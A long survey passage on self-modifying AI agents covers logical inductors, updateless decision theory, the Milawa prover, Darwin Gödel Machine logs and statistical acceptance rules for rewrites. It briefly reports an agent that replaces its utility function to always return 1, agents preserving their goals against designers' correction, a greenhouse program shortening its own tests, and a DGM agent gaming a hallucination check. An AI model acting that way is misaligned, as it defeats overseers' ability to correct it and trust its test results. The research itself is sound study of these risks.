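The property also has to blur the later probability slightly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, explains that the exact version is neither true nor desirable. For example, let G be the statement "next week's probability of G will be below 0.5". If the inductor could condition on the exact figure, and that figure was 0.49, self-trust would require it to give G a probability of 0.49, even though G would then certainly be true. Blurring the figure removes the conflict because, when the probability is very close to 0.5, the inductor can't determine which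 side of 0.5 it will be on.

Logical inductors thus have much of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for provers, since they accept their later conclusions without first reaching them. But this result covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm after more computing, and a rewrite may produce a different algorithm. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Finally, a theory of beliefs doesn't determine how an agent should act on them.

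### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport work on the missing part, decisions, by asking when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to change how it decides. An agent with no such reason will not be motivated to remove its own safeguards.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on an agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Suppose a robot uses a soldering iron to rewire itself today so that it will turn left tomorrow. Another robot could make the same movements with the iron,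 change nothing, and still turn left tomorrow. Both get the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewiring.

The proof is short, but it violates Vinge's principle, since the agent works out all its future actions in advance. Demski and colleagues therefore consider an agent that chooses each action separately, when the situation arises. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks that it will probably press red the other time, it presses red this time too. It would then do better to rewrite itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

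Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption. They then prove that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, even though it knows only the rule for choosing its later actions, not the actions. This respects Vinge's principle much better. But each self-modification in their model may change the response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it knew the action, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this requirement nearly breaks the principle.

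The proofs are presented as preliminary sketches, and the results concern stability more than improvement. In the model, an unmodified agent can do anything that a modified one can, so a rewrite cannot serve its usual purposes of making a program faster or more capable.

### Milawa: a checker that replaces itself

One working program, Milawa, replaces part of itself only after a proof. It is a theorem prover, which finds and checks mathematical proofs. Jared Davis built it for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) asked whether one can establish in advance that a useful theorem prover is sound.

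Milawa starts with a simple proof checker, A, which accepts only very small steps. Davis also wrote a second checker, B, which accepts larger ones. For instance, B might reorder a long sum in one step where A needs a separate line for every swap. Before Milawa may use B, A must accept a proof of this statement:

If B accepts a formula, then A's rules also allow a proof of it.

Once A has checked the proof, B takes over and checks the corresponding proof for a third checker, C, and so on. The last in the series is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs, split problems into cases and simplify formulas by rewriting them. Davis had already used this prover to produce the proofs that justify the series, in a form that the early checkers could read. These proofs contain about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

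Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because A checks a weaker statement than the one a proof-based agent needs. The statement compares what two programs accept, without asserting that the accepted formulas are true. A therefore never has to establish that whatever it proves is true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The axioms also don't have to get weaker along the series. Every checker can be traced back to A's original rules, so the series could in principle continue indefinitely.

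However, the logic never changes, so A could also have accepted any formula that B accepts, given a longer proof. Milawa's rewrites can shorten proofs and save time, but they can't extend what is provable. Milawa also doesn't have to show that a new checker is useful, which is the Gödel machine's hardest task, because Davis judged that himself and wrote the checkers.

If A accepted a false statement, it might approve a faulty B, and every later checker could inherit the fault. Myreen and Davis addressed this risk in the conference paper *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. They used HOL4, a separate theorem prover, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, the 2,000 lines of Lisp at its core, follows that logic. Myreen had already verified a program for running Lisp, which *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes as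 about 7,000 processor instructions long. The combined theorem states that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on this program.

*Milawa*, a page in the manual for the related prover ACL2, explains that the HOL4 proof covers the kernel, and the proofs that Milawa checks extend the result to the large prover at the end of the series. In the journal version of the paper, Davis and Myreen (2015) believed this to be the most comprehensive evidence of a theorem prover's soundness up to then.

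HOL4 can prove Milawa sound because its logic is stronger than Milawa's, just as T1 is stronger than T0. The proof assumes that HOL4 itself is sound and that the formal description of the processor is accurate. No proof can guarantee that a factory made a particular chip correctly or that nothing interferes with it while it runs. The theorem also doesn't show that Milawa will find a proof that someone wants, or that its search will finish. If a user asks for a proof that a program is safe but defines "safe" badly, Milawa may correctly prove that the program meets the definition even though the program isn't safe.

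## How small errors of choice can grow over many rewrites

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is useful, and it may never find such a proof. An agent could instead make whatever change it expects to bring the most utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that this does no harm if the agent chooses perfectly and judges its future in the right way. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that an agent whose choices are only slightly worse than perfect can eventually lose all the utility it could have gained.

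### An agent that chooses its next policy

In Everitt and colleagues' model, time runs in steps. A policy here assigns an action to every possible history of past actions and observations. At each step the current policy picks an action in the world, such as opening a valve, and also picks the policy that will choose at the next step. If it picks itself, nothing changes. The agent can switch at any time, at no cost, to any policy that has a name, and the names could be all possible computer programs. (Some policies must go without a name, because there are always more rules for choosing among names than there are names.)

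Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent gives later utility less weight by multiplying it by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

total = u(1) + γ × u(2) + γ² × u(3) + ...

With γ = 0.9, one unit of utility ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. The largest possible total is 1/(1-γ), which is 10 in this case.

The agent's utility depends on what happens in the world, not on whether the agent rewrites itself, so rewriting carries no penalty. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because some rewrites are useful, such as those that save computing time, and it would be hard to write a penalty that spares only those.

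Whether the agent makes harmful rewrites then depends on how it evaluates the future. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded for winning at chess plays through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, so it makes the replacement and has no further reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will make all later choices. It therefore predicts that the replacement would change nothing, and may or may not make it. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its successor will make the later choices. A successor that valued every result equally would win fewer games, so the realistic agent keeps its utility function.

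The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then at every later step the policy in use does exactly as well, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have done in its place. To prove this one step at a time, suppose the current policy is optimal and a possible successor would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so choosing this successor would lower its current expected utility. An agent with an optimal policy therefore doesn't choose it, and the successor it does choose is optimal too.

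Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues say his proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, whereas theirs covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem doesn't cover histories that the agent never reaches, so a later policy may be useless in situations that should not arise. The agent would also preserve a bad utility function just as it would a good one, and Everitt and colleagues note that it would resist designers who tried to correct it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how much utility every possible successor would bring. This removes the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, in which an agent must approve a successor without being able to work out what it will do.

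### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues kept the model and the realistic way of judging the future, but considered four agents, each imperfect in a different way. The first may make choices whose expected total utility falls short of the best available by up to ε. The other three choose perfectly but have something wrong in what they know. The second has a utility function that is off by up to ε at any step. The third has wrong beliefs, and the probability it gives to any set of possible next observations is off by up to ε. The fourth is impatient, with a discount factor lower than the correct one.

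The loss at step t is the difference between the utility still attainable from that step onwards and the utility the agent can expect with its current policy. It is not discounted for the steps before t. The table gives the largest possible loss for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, where a loss of 10 means losing all the attainable utility.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss at step t | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
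|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | min(ε/γ^(t-1), 1/(1-γ)) | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1-γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1-γ) - 2/(1-γ(1-ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The first bound, which is an average over the observations the agent may receive, starts as the smallest of the three, passes the bound for a wrong utility function at step 30, and reaches the maximum at step 67. The starting values are a poor guide to which imperfection is worse, because an ε of 0.01 is an error in the whole future total in the first row and at each step in the second.

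Impatience can cause a large loss from the start. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99, which makes the maximum 100, but the agent uses 0.9. It may then prefer full utility for about six and a half steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for the same period and full utility forever after. Measured with the correct factor, this choice loses about 87 of the possible 100. But the bound on this loss doesn't grow with t either.

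### Why discounting lets the loss grow

At step 1, the agent multiplies any utility at step 67 by 0.9 to the power of 66, which is slightly less than 0.001. A policy that earns nothing from step 67 onwards loses the 10 units available from then on. At step 1, the agent counts that loss as less than 0.01, so an agent that can be wrong by 0.01 may choose this policy. More generally, a loss of δ from step t onwards counts as γ^(t-1) × δ at step 1. The agent may accept the loss if this is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t-1).

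Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this bound. It has two actions, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0. A new version takes over at every step. With the figures above, the first 66 versions take the good action and all later versions take the bad one.

The founder falls short of the best possible total by about 0.0096, which is within its tolerance of ε = 0.01. The second version is one step closer to the failure, so its shortfall is about 0.0106, which is outside the tolerance. The model allows this because ε limits only the founder's error as calculated at step 1. The permitted shortfall can therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11 percent, at each step.

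However, the t in the formula counts time steps, not rewrites, and a single rewrite that introduces a latent fault can cause the same loss. The founder could immediately switch to a policy that takes the good action until step 66 and the bad one afterwards, and never modify itself again.

A rare event can have the same effect as a distant one. Suppose a rewrite makes the greenhouse program fail for good if all its sensors lose power at the first step, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The program would then lose the 9 units available after that step, but the expected loss is 0.009, so it may accept the rewrite. Tětek and colleagues use a similar case to show that their bound can hold only on average. If the rare event happens, the agent can lose almost everything at once, however small ε is.

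An agent with a wrong utility function doesn't deteriorate this way, because it still chooses perfectly by its own standard. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it, so all its successors pursue the same slightly wrong goal equally well. Suppose one action is really worth 1 and another 0.98, and the agent values both at 0.99. It may take the worse action every time and lose 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 0.2. The future loss measured from any later step is also 0.2. The agent with wrong beliefs doesn't deteriorate this way either. Its forecasts get less accurate the further ahead it looks, but it makes the same kind of forecast at every step, and its successors are no worse at forecasting.

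Making better choices delays the loss only slightly. If ε is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, the bound reaches its maximum at step 111, 44 steps later than before. Discounting the future less delays the loss more. With γ = 0.99 and the original ε, the bound reaches its maximum of 100 at step 918.

### What the bound assumes

Whether this counts as a loss depends on why the agent discounts. If the designers also care less about later utility, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standard and have no reason to complain. Tětek and colleagues address the case where the designers care about the long run but added discounting for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computing. I think this case is more realistic for a machine meant to run for years, but the result matters little outside it.

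The bound is also a worst case. Nothing in the model pushes the agent towards the most harmful successor it would tolerate, and Tětek and colleagues say such agents need not do this badly. For agents with a wrong utility function, they also analysed random errors and found an example with an expected loss of ε/(2(1-γ)), a quarter of the worst case. They have no such result for an agent that makes suboptimal choices, the only imperfection whose bound grows, so its typical loss remains unknown.

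Two other assumptions make the model harsher than most real systems. The first is that the agent can turn itself into almost anything at any step, whereas a coding agent usually edits a few files at a time. Tětek and colleagues reply that many limited changes may add up to an almost unlimited one. The second is that nobody outside the system corrects the agent. If someone held every new version to the same tolerance of 0.01, measured from the step at which it takes over, the loss could not grow. The second version in their example would fail that check. But the check would have to detect a failure 65 steps ahead, and the first 56 versions would pass a test that covers only the next ten steps.

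The agent in the model also does not account for its own unreliability. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it made mistakes would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They point out that its reasoning about its mistakes would be subject to the same errors as its other reasoning.

### Rewrites that outgrow the evidence

Real agents must judge rewrites from a limited number of tests, which is one likely source of bad choices. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) examines a system that learns from examples and can also rewrite the set of rules it is able to learn. A larger set may contain a better rule, but the system needs more examples to find it reliably. The paper calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

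They measure the size of the set by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule for every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the greenhouse program can learn only rules of the form "open the valve if the moisture is below x". For a single recorded hour, x can be set to give either answer. For two hours with different moisture, no x opens the valve in the wetter hour and keeps it shut in the drier one, so the VC dimension is one. If rewrites let the rule also depend on the date, the temperature and the last fifty readings, the program may be able to fit any combination of answers for a hundred recorded hours. A perfect score on those hours would then be no evidence that it will water correctly in the next one.

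Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning only if the set of all the rules it could reach has finite capacity. The guarantee is that some number of examples, fixed in advance, will very probably be enough to find a rule close to the best in the set, wherever the examples come from. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because a version with only one rule has a capacity of zero, but an endless series of such versions could include every possible rule.

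They also prove that some systems will cross this limit. The proof assumes that a rewrite can always add capacity without worsening the fit to the existing examples, and that the system's utility function rewards capacity. Such a system accepts one enlargement after another. The second assumption makes this result much weaker as a prediction, since few designers would reward size for its own sake. Without that reward, a system with no cap on capacity can still cross the limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

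Their remedy is a pair of tests called Two-Gate. A new version must stay within a cap on capacity set before anyone looks at the validation data, and it must beat the current version on those data by a clear margin. Suppose the cap and the amount of data ensure that every measured error rate is within 2 percentage points of the true one. If the measured rate falls from 26 to 20 percent, the true rate must have fallen by at least 2 points, because the two measurements can be off by at most 4 points combined. If every rewrite must lower the true rate by at least 2 points, and the best possible rate under the cap is 10 percent, a system that starts at 30 percent can make at most ten rewrites.

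The guarantee fails if the system can edit the tests themselves, as the greenhouse program did when it shortened its tests. Wang and colleagues say that something outside the system must protect the tests, or that every change to them must pass an equally strict test, and they don't claim to have solved the resulting regress. The theorem also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but an agent that acts in the world changes the data it later sees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well even where worst-case theory gives no useful guarantee, so exceeding the cap doesn't mean that learning will fail. Finding a usable measure of capacity for an agent that edits its code, tools and memory together is still an open problem.

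In a follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying system can keep passing its tests while it becomes harder to correct. They propose applying a small, fixed set of corrections to each new version and measuring how much that version learns from them. They accept that keeping a system correctable may reduce its performance, and compare this tradeoff to keeping a safe braking distance.

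Their experiment gives this only weak support. They trained a small classifier on artificial data for either a set amount of training or 2.4 times that amount. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. The gap between the test and training error measures rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the reported uncertainties were 0.034 and 0.037. When both versions then received the same corrections, accuracy on new correction data improved by 0.50 percentage points with shorter training and 0.44 with longer training, a difference far smaller than the uncertainties. The classifier didn't rewrite itself, and its set of possible rules stayed fixed, so the experiment tests the effect of longer training, not the theorem about growing capacity.

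## The Darwin Gödel Machine: what single rewrites repaired and broke

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025; ICLR 2026), kept the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with tests. Their system, the DGM, turned a simple coding agent into a much better one in about two weeks. They also published the logs of their runs, so other researchers can check what each rewrite did.

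### How the machine makes and tests a rewrite

The founder consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a Python program that gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. The DGM can change the Python program but not the model's weights.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

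weight = 1/(1 + e^(-10 × (score - 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children)

The score is the share of tasks the agent solves, and "children" is the number of working agents already built from it. The formula favours agents that score well and have few children. Among agents with no children, one that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20 percent has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, close to the weaker agent's. Every agent in the archive with a less than perfect score can still be selected.

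The system then picks a random task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt and the results of tests that the parent never saw. It proposes one improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. Its instructions require an improvement that would help with any project, not just the failed task. In some rounds the system skips this step and uses a goal its designers wrote, such as dealing with attempts that end without changing the code.

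The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, without seeing the failure that led to it.

The DGM tests new agents in stages because testing is expensive. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, a new agent first tries 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 and is one of the two best in the archive then tries another 140.

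The archive admits any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A low-scoring agent may contain a feature that later versions can use. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops in score, in rounds 4 and 56.

Agents can't edit the code that chooses parents and manages the archive, or the step that writes the proposals. *Hyperagents* (2026), a later extension of the DGM, makes the proposal-writing step editable.

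### The gains and where they came from

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the founder. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Some of the rewrites behind these gains were simple. Changes to the editing tool let agents view a few lines of a file and replace a piece of text, instead of handling whole files. Later agents attempted each task several times and had a model choose the best result.

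Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Founder makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

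The Polyglot figures in the table come from a small subset of the tasks. On the full set, the best agent scored 30.7 percent instead of 38.0, while the founder's score hardly differed. Luck probably explains part of this drop, because a search that picks the highest of many measured scores tends to pick one raised by chance.

The SWE-bench improvement is more than luck, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the founder solved 19.0 percent of the tasks and the best agent 59.5 percent. The corresponding test on Polyglot was much less convincing, as the score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. In a side study on hallucination, in which a model makes things up, they also report an agent that gamed the check meant to detect it.

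The full DGM scored higher than the version in which the initial agent makes every edit. The paper attributes this to self-improvement, arguing that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. But these scores reflect dozens of rewrites and the selection among them, so they can't show what a single rewrite does.

### Did a rewrite repair the failure that prompted it?

The published logs allow a direct test, because they record which failure prompted each rewrite and which tasks the new agent then solved. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, October 2026) reports this test. It is a single-author preprint that nobody has replicated yet.

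Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If it made no difference which failure o1 read about, that failure would have a 1 in 10 chance of being among the 4. He worked out this chance for every rewrite and added the results to get the number of repairs expected by chance. The calculation depends on the DGM picking the failure at random. If it had picked the easiest failures, the new agents would have repaired them more often even if reading about them made no difference.

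He used six runs: the full DGM, the version in which the founder makes every edit and the version without an archive, each on both sets of tasks. He counted a rewrite if a failed task had prompted it and the new agent worked and had tried that task again. Of the 145 rewrites counted, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, against 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3 percent for those failures and 11.6 percent for the parents' other failures. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from -8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so there is no sign that rewrites repaired the failures that prompted them more often than other failures. The two runs of the full DGM gave a similar result, with 6 repairs in 76 rewrites against 9.7 expected.

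The rewrites are not independent, because the result of one affects which agents become parents later. Many standard tests don't allow for this, so He used one that works like a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each rewrite, bets at fair odds that the new agent will repair the failure that prompted the rewrite. If the prompting failure makes no difference, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however earlier results affect later rewrites. Reaching 20 dollars would therefore be evidence that the failure matters, but on the DGM logs the gambler finished with 15 cents.

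He also used a more conventional version of the test to estimate how large an effect the data could reveal. If reading about a failure raised its chance of repair by 10 percentage points, roughly doubling it, the test would detect the effect 96 percent of the time. It would detect a 6-point effect 72 percent of the time and could easily miss smaller ones.

The diagnoses may still have been useful despite this result. A change that makes every failure equally likely to be repaired can be very valuable, but this test can't detect it. Such changes would be expected, since o1 had instructions to propose general improvements. Early in one run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines. A correct diagnosis can also fail to lead to a repair if the task has a second difficulty that the rewrite doesn't address.

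Another limitation is that the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, date from 2024. Newer models may be better at turning a diagnosis into a working repair.

### Targeted repairs that did more harm than good

He also ran experiments in which he showed the editor the failure directly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of written instructions. He then gave the same model one question it had got wrong, together with the correct answer, and had it rewrite the instructions. This time the rewrites fixed the question shown more often than expected by chance, in 14 of 27 cases against an expected 7.6.

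However, the average score fell by 19 percentage points. On average, a rewrite repaired about 10 of the model's 37 wrong answers (28 percent) and broke about 44 of its 143 right ones (31 percent). In more than half of these regressions, the fault was in the answer's form. The original instructions had told the model to reason briefly and finish with a line beginning "Answer:". Most rewrites changed this line, after which the model often ran out of space or gave its answer in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

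A second study by He kept the rules about length and format where the editor couldn't change them. The average change was between -1.0 and -0.2 points. The two studies differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that protecting the rules caused the difference in results, but protecting them is an easy precaution.

A wrong diagnosis can also preserve a fault. In another test, He added a bad rule to the instructions, telling the model to write counts as words. The model obeyed and answered "five", which the scoring program marked wrong because it expected "5". He examined 12 rewrites prompted by failures of this kind. In 6 of them, the diagnosis blamed the model for not following the rule, although it had. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and 2 stated the bad rule more firmly. (The preprint is inconsistent about who classified these diagnoses, naming an AI assistant in one place and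 He in another.)

### Seven tasks repaired, six broken

In the DGM logs, He counted the SWE-bench tasks whose results changed between parent and child. A typical rewrite repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The score alone would show only a net gain of about one task.

Some of the changes in score are noise, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and the DGM tested each agent only once. Over 39 rewrites, the average change was +1.1 percentage points with a standard deviation of 7.2, which is not clearly different from zero. One estimate is that noise accounts for a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which leaves real variation with a standard deviation of about 6.4. If this estimate is right, rewrites did change the agents' abilities, but the losses were nearly as large as the gains.

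The best score still rose from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose each rewrite is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 6 points, and an agent at 20 percent has one child at 26 and another at 14. The archive keeps both, but the one at 26 is more likely to become a parent. Five successful rewrites along one line of descent lead to 50 percent, and the failed ones cost only the money spent making and testing them. Without an archive, every bad rewrite that still runs would become the starting point for the next.

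To simulate the DGM, He used rewrites whose average effect was zero, along with the real system's selection rules and the variation measured in the logs. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the median best score was 51 percent, compared with 50 percent in the actual run. For the version in which the founder makes every edit, the simulation gave 44 percent and the actual run 39 percent. For the run without an archive, the simulation gave 24 percent and the actual run 23 percent, but this match means little because He assumed that the rewrites in that run had no real effect.

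The simulation takes its settings from the same runs it reproduces, so it shows that selection could have produced the rise without well-aimed rewrites, but not that it did. Selection among rewrites that are good and bad in equal measure can still find a much better agent, and the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the final agent is one.

In 90 percent of the simulated runs, the full system's best score was between 37 and 65 percent. When the founder made every edit, the range was 31 to 59 percent. With ranges this wide, the 11-point difference that Zhang and colleagues found between these versions of the DGM on SWE-bench could be chance. Their Polyglot results varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs of the full system.

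He did find one advantage of letting agents edit themselves. On SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts produced a working agent when the parent made the edit, against 33 percent when the founder did. The founder's rate fell from 42 percent in the first half of its run to 23 percent in the second, as the agents it edited became less like it. Among the agents that worked, however, those with better parents did not improve more. The logs therefore support only part of the argument from self-improvement, since agents that edited themselves broke down less often but their successful rewrites weren't more valuable.

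An agent's own score may therefore be a poor guide to how good its children will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, chooses parents by the pooled test results of an agent and all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method but changes how the system selects evidence for the editor. The editor may see two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents from different branches at the same task, instead of one failed attempt.

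### How much improvement is enough?

An archive can keep bad rewrites because nobody uses its agents for real work. Replacing an agent in daily use requires a stricter rule that rejects a new version unless it is better overall. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) derives such a rule for systems that rewrite their harness.

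Each attempt at a task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and Z is the share of attempts on which the incumbent fails. If the incumbent solves a task four times out of five, one fifth of that task's weight counts as failed and four fifths as working. The change in average reward then has two parts:

total change = L + (1 - Z) × C

L is the contribution from failed tasks, which is the average gain on them multiplied by Z. C is the average change on working tasks, and it may be negative. Now suppose that the average size of the changes on working tasks, counting gains and losses alike, is at most δ. In the worst case all these changes are losses, so C is at least -δ, and therefore:

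total change ≥ L - (1 - Z)δ

The rewrite is sure to be an improvement on average if L is greater than (1 - Z)δ.

If an agent fails 30 of 100 tasks, then Z = 0.3. With δ = 0.05, (1 - Z)δ is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and L must be greater than that. The rewrite could lose up to 3.5 of the 70 tasks that worked, so it has to gain more than 3.5 of the 30 that failed, an average of more than about 0.117 per failed task.

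The typical DGM rewrite would fail this condition. If its parent solved half of the 58 tasks, breaking 6 of those 29 is an average change of about 0.21, four times the limit. But the condition is sufficient for improvement, not necessary, and it rejects some rewrites that help. With 7 repairs and 6 regressions, the typical rewrite gained one task in 58, or about 0.017. That gain could easily be noise, since the standard deviation of a single evaluation in He's simulation is 0.023.

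### Allowing for measurement error

Nobody knows the true values of L, Z and the average change on working tasks. They have to be estimated from a limited number of tests, so Cai and colleagues require a margin for error. Their rule has the same name as Wang and colleagues' Two-Gate, but it is a different test. It accepts a rewrite if the estimate of L reaches a threshold τ, the estimated change on working tasks is at most δ, and the following margin is positive:

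margin = τ - e_L - (1 - Z + e_Z)(δ + e_D)

Here Z is the estimated failure rate, and e_L, e_Z and e_D are the largest likely errors in the three estimates. If each error is 0.02 in the example above, the last term is 0.72 × 0.07, or about 0.050. Then τ must be greater than 0.070, so these errors double the improvement required.

If the rule accepts a rewrite, the margin is a lower bound on its true gain. With τ = 0.08, for instance, the agent should improve by at least about 0.01. The bound can fail if the validation tasks are misleading, but the designers can limit the chance that a step adopts a rewrite that falls short of its margin. If that limit is 1 percent, a system that considers 1,000 rewrites should adopt no more than about 10 that fall short, on average. The limit does not cap the share of adopted rewrites that fall short, so if the system adopts only 10 in total, all of them could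 do so without breaking the guarantee.

### How the guarantee adds up

In the first section's example from Wei and colleagues, twenty accepted rewrites could each cause a loss of one percentage point, for a total of twenty. Under the Two-Gate rule, each accepted rewrite has a positive margin, so together they add up to a gain.

If the designers expect to consider 20 rewrites and accept a 5 percent risk of adopting any bad ones, they can allow a risk of 0.25 percent at each step. This works because the chance of at least one bad adoption is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, even if each rewrite depends on the earlier ones. If the system adopts 8 of the 20, each with a margin of 0.01, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the final agent is at least 0.08 better than the founder.

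The sum is valid only if the incumbent is tested again after each adoption, because old results describe an agent no longer in use. The mix of tasks users ask for must also stay the same. If it changes, Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for the shift, which can cancel the guaranteed gain.

More importantly, the guarantee covers the average over all tasks, not each one. A rewrite that completely ruins 1 in 100 working tasks lowers their average by only 0.01, within a limit of 0.05. In the greenhouse, that one task could be the hour when all four sensors lose power. The next rewrite may ruin another rare task while the average keeps rising. Cai and colleagues show how to protect chosen groups of tasks separately, but someone has to choose the groups and collect enough test results for each.

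### Why the rule stops accepting improvements

As an agent gets better, it has less left to gain, but the improvement the rule requires doesn't shrink to zero, so at some point no rewrite can pass.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. An agent that fails a share Z of its tasks can gain at most Z. Even with perfect measurement, the rule requires a gain of more than (1 - Z)δ. With δ = 0.05, no rewrite can meet this requirement once Z falls to about 0.048, a success rate of about 95.2 percent. If measurement errors add another 0.05 to the requirement, this limit drops to about 90.5 percent.

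The Two-Gate rule creates this ceiling because it counts the full allowance δ as a loss even if a rewrite breaks nothing. The agent may still have room to improve. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which subtracts the losses measured for each rewrite. A harmless rewrite then needs only a gain larger than the measurement error to be accepted.

This replaces a fixed ceiling with a need for more testing as the agent improves. When an agent is 0.01 short of a perfect average, no rewrite can gain more than 0.01, so the errors must be smaller than that. In the case Cai and colleagues work out, the number of test tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly with the square of 1 divided by the remaining gap, so both rise about a hundredfold when the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. They also prove that, in the worst case, the testing needed by any validation method must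 grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the gap, rather than to its square. This minimum is only three runs for Z = 0.3 and a gap of 0.01, so the proof helps show how the amount of testing grows but not how much testing to plan for.

Their experiment shows that a shortage of test data can stop progress long before an agent is nearly perfect. They generated 288 rewrites of a program that solves data-science coding tasks. The original validation used 48 tasks for each starting agent and accepted only 2 rewrites. Larger follow-up tests on separate tasks suggested that between 26 and 39 percent of the rewrites met the target, depending on how the system had generated them, although the uncertainty was large.

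One rejected rewrite had an estimated L of 0.146, almost three times the required 0.05. It failed validation because, with so few tasks, the true value could have been as low as 0.038. Fresh runs later showed an overall gain of at least 0.055 on the follow-up tasks. The experiment's target was also far looser than the theory requires, because it allowed an average change of 0.50 on working tasks. A gain of 0.05 makes up for that only if the agent fails more than 90 percent of the time. A target strict enough to guarantee progress would have needed even more test data.

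## SlopCodeBench: coding agents that keep extending their own code

The DGM's archive let it abandon a bad rewrite and build on an earlier version. Programmers maintaining ordinary software usually build each change on the latest version, including its faults. Software engineers have studied this situation since about 1970, and two recent benchmarks test coding agents in it.

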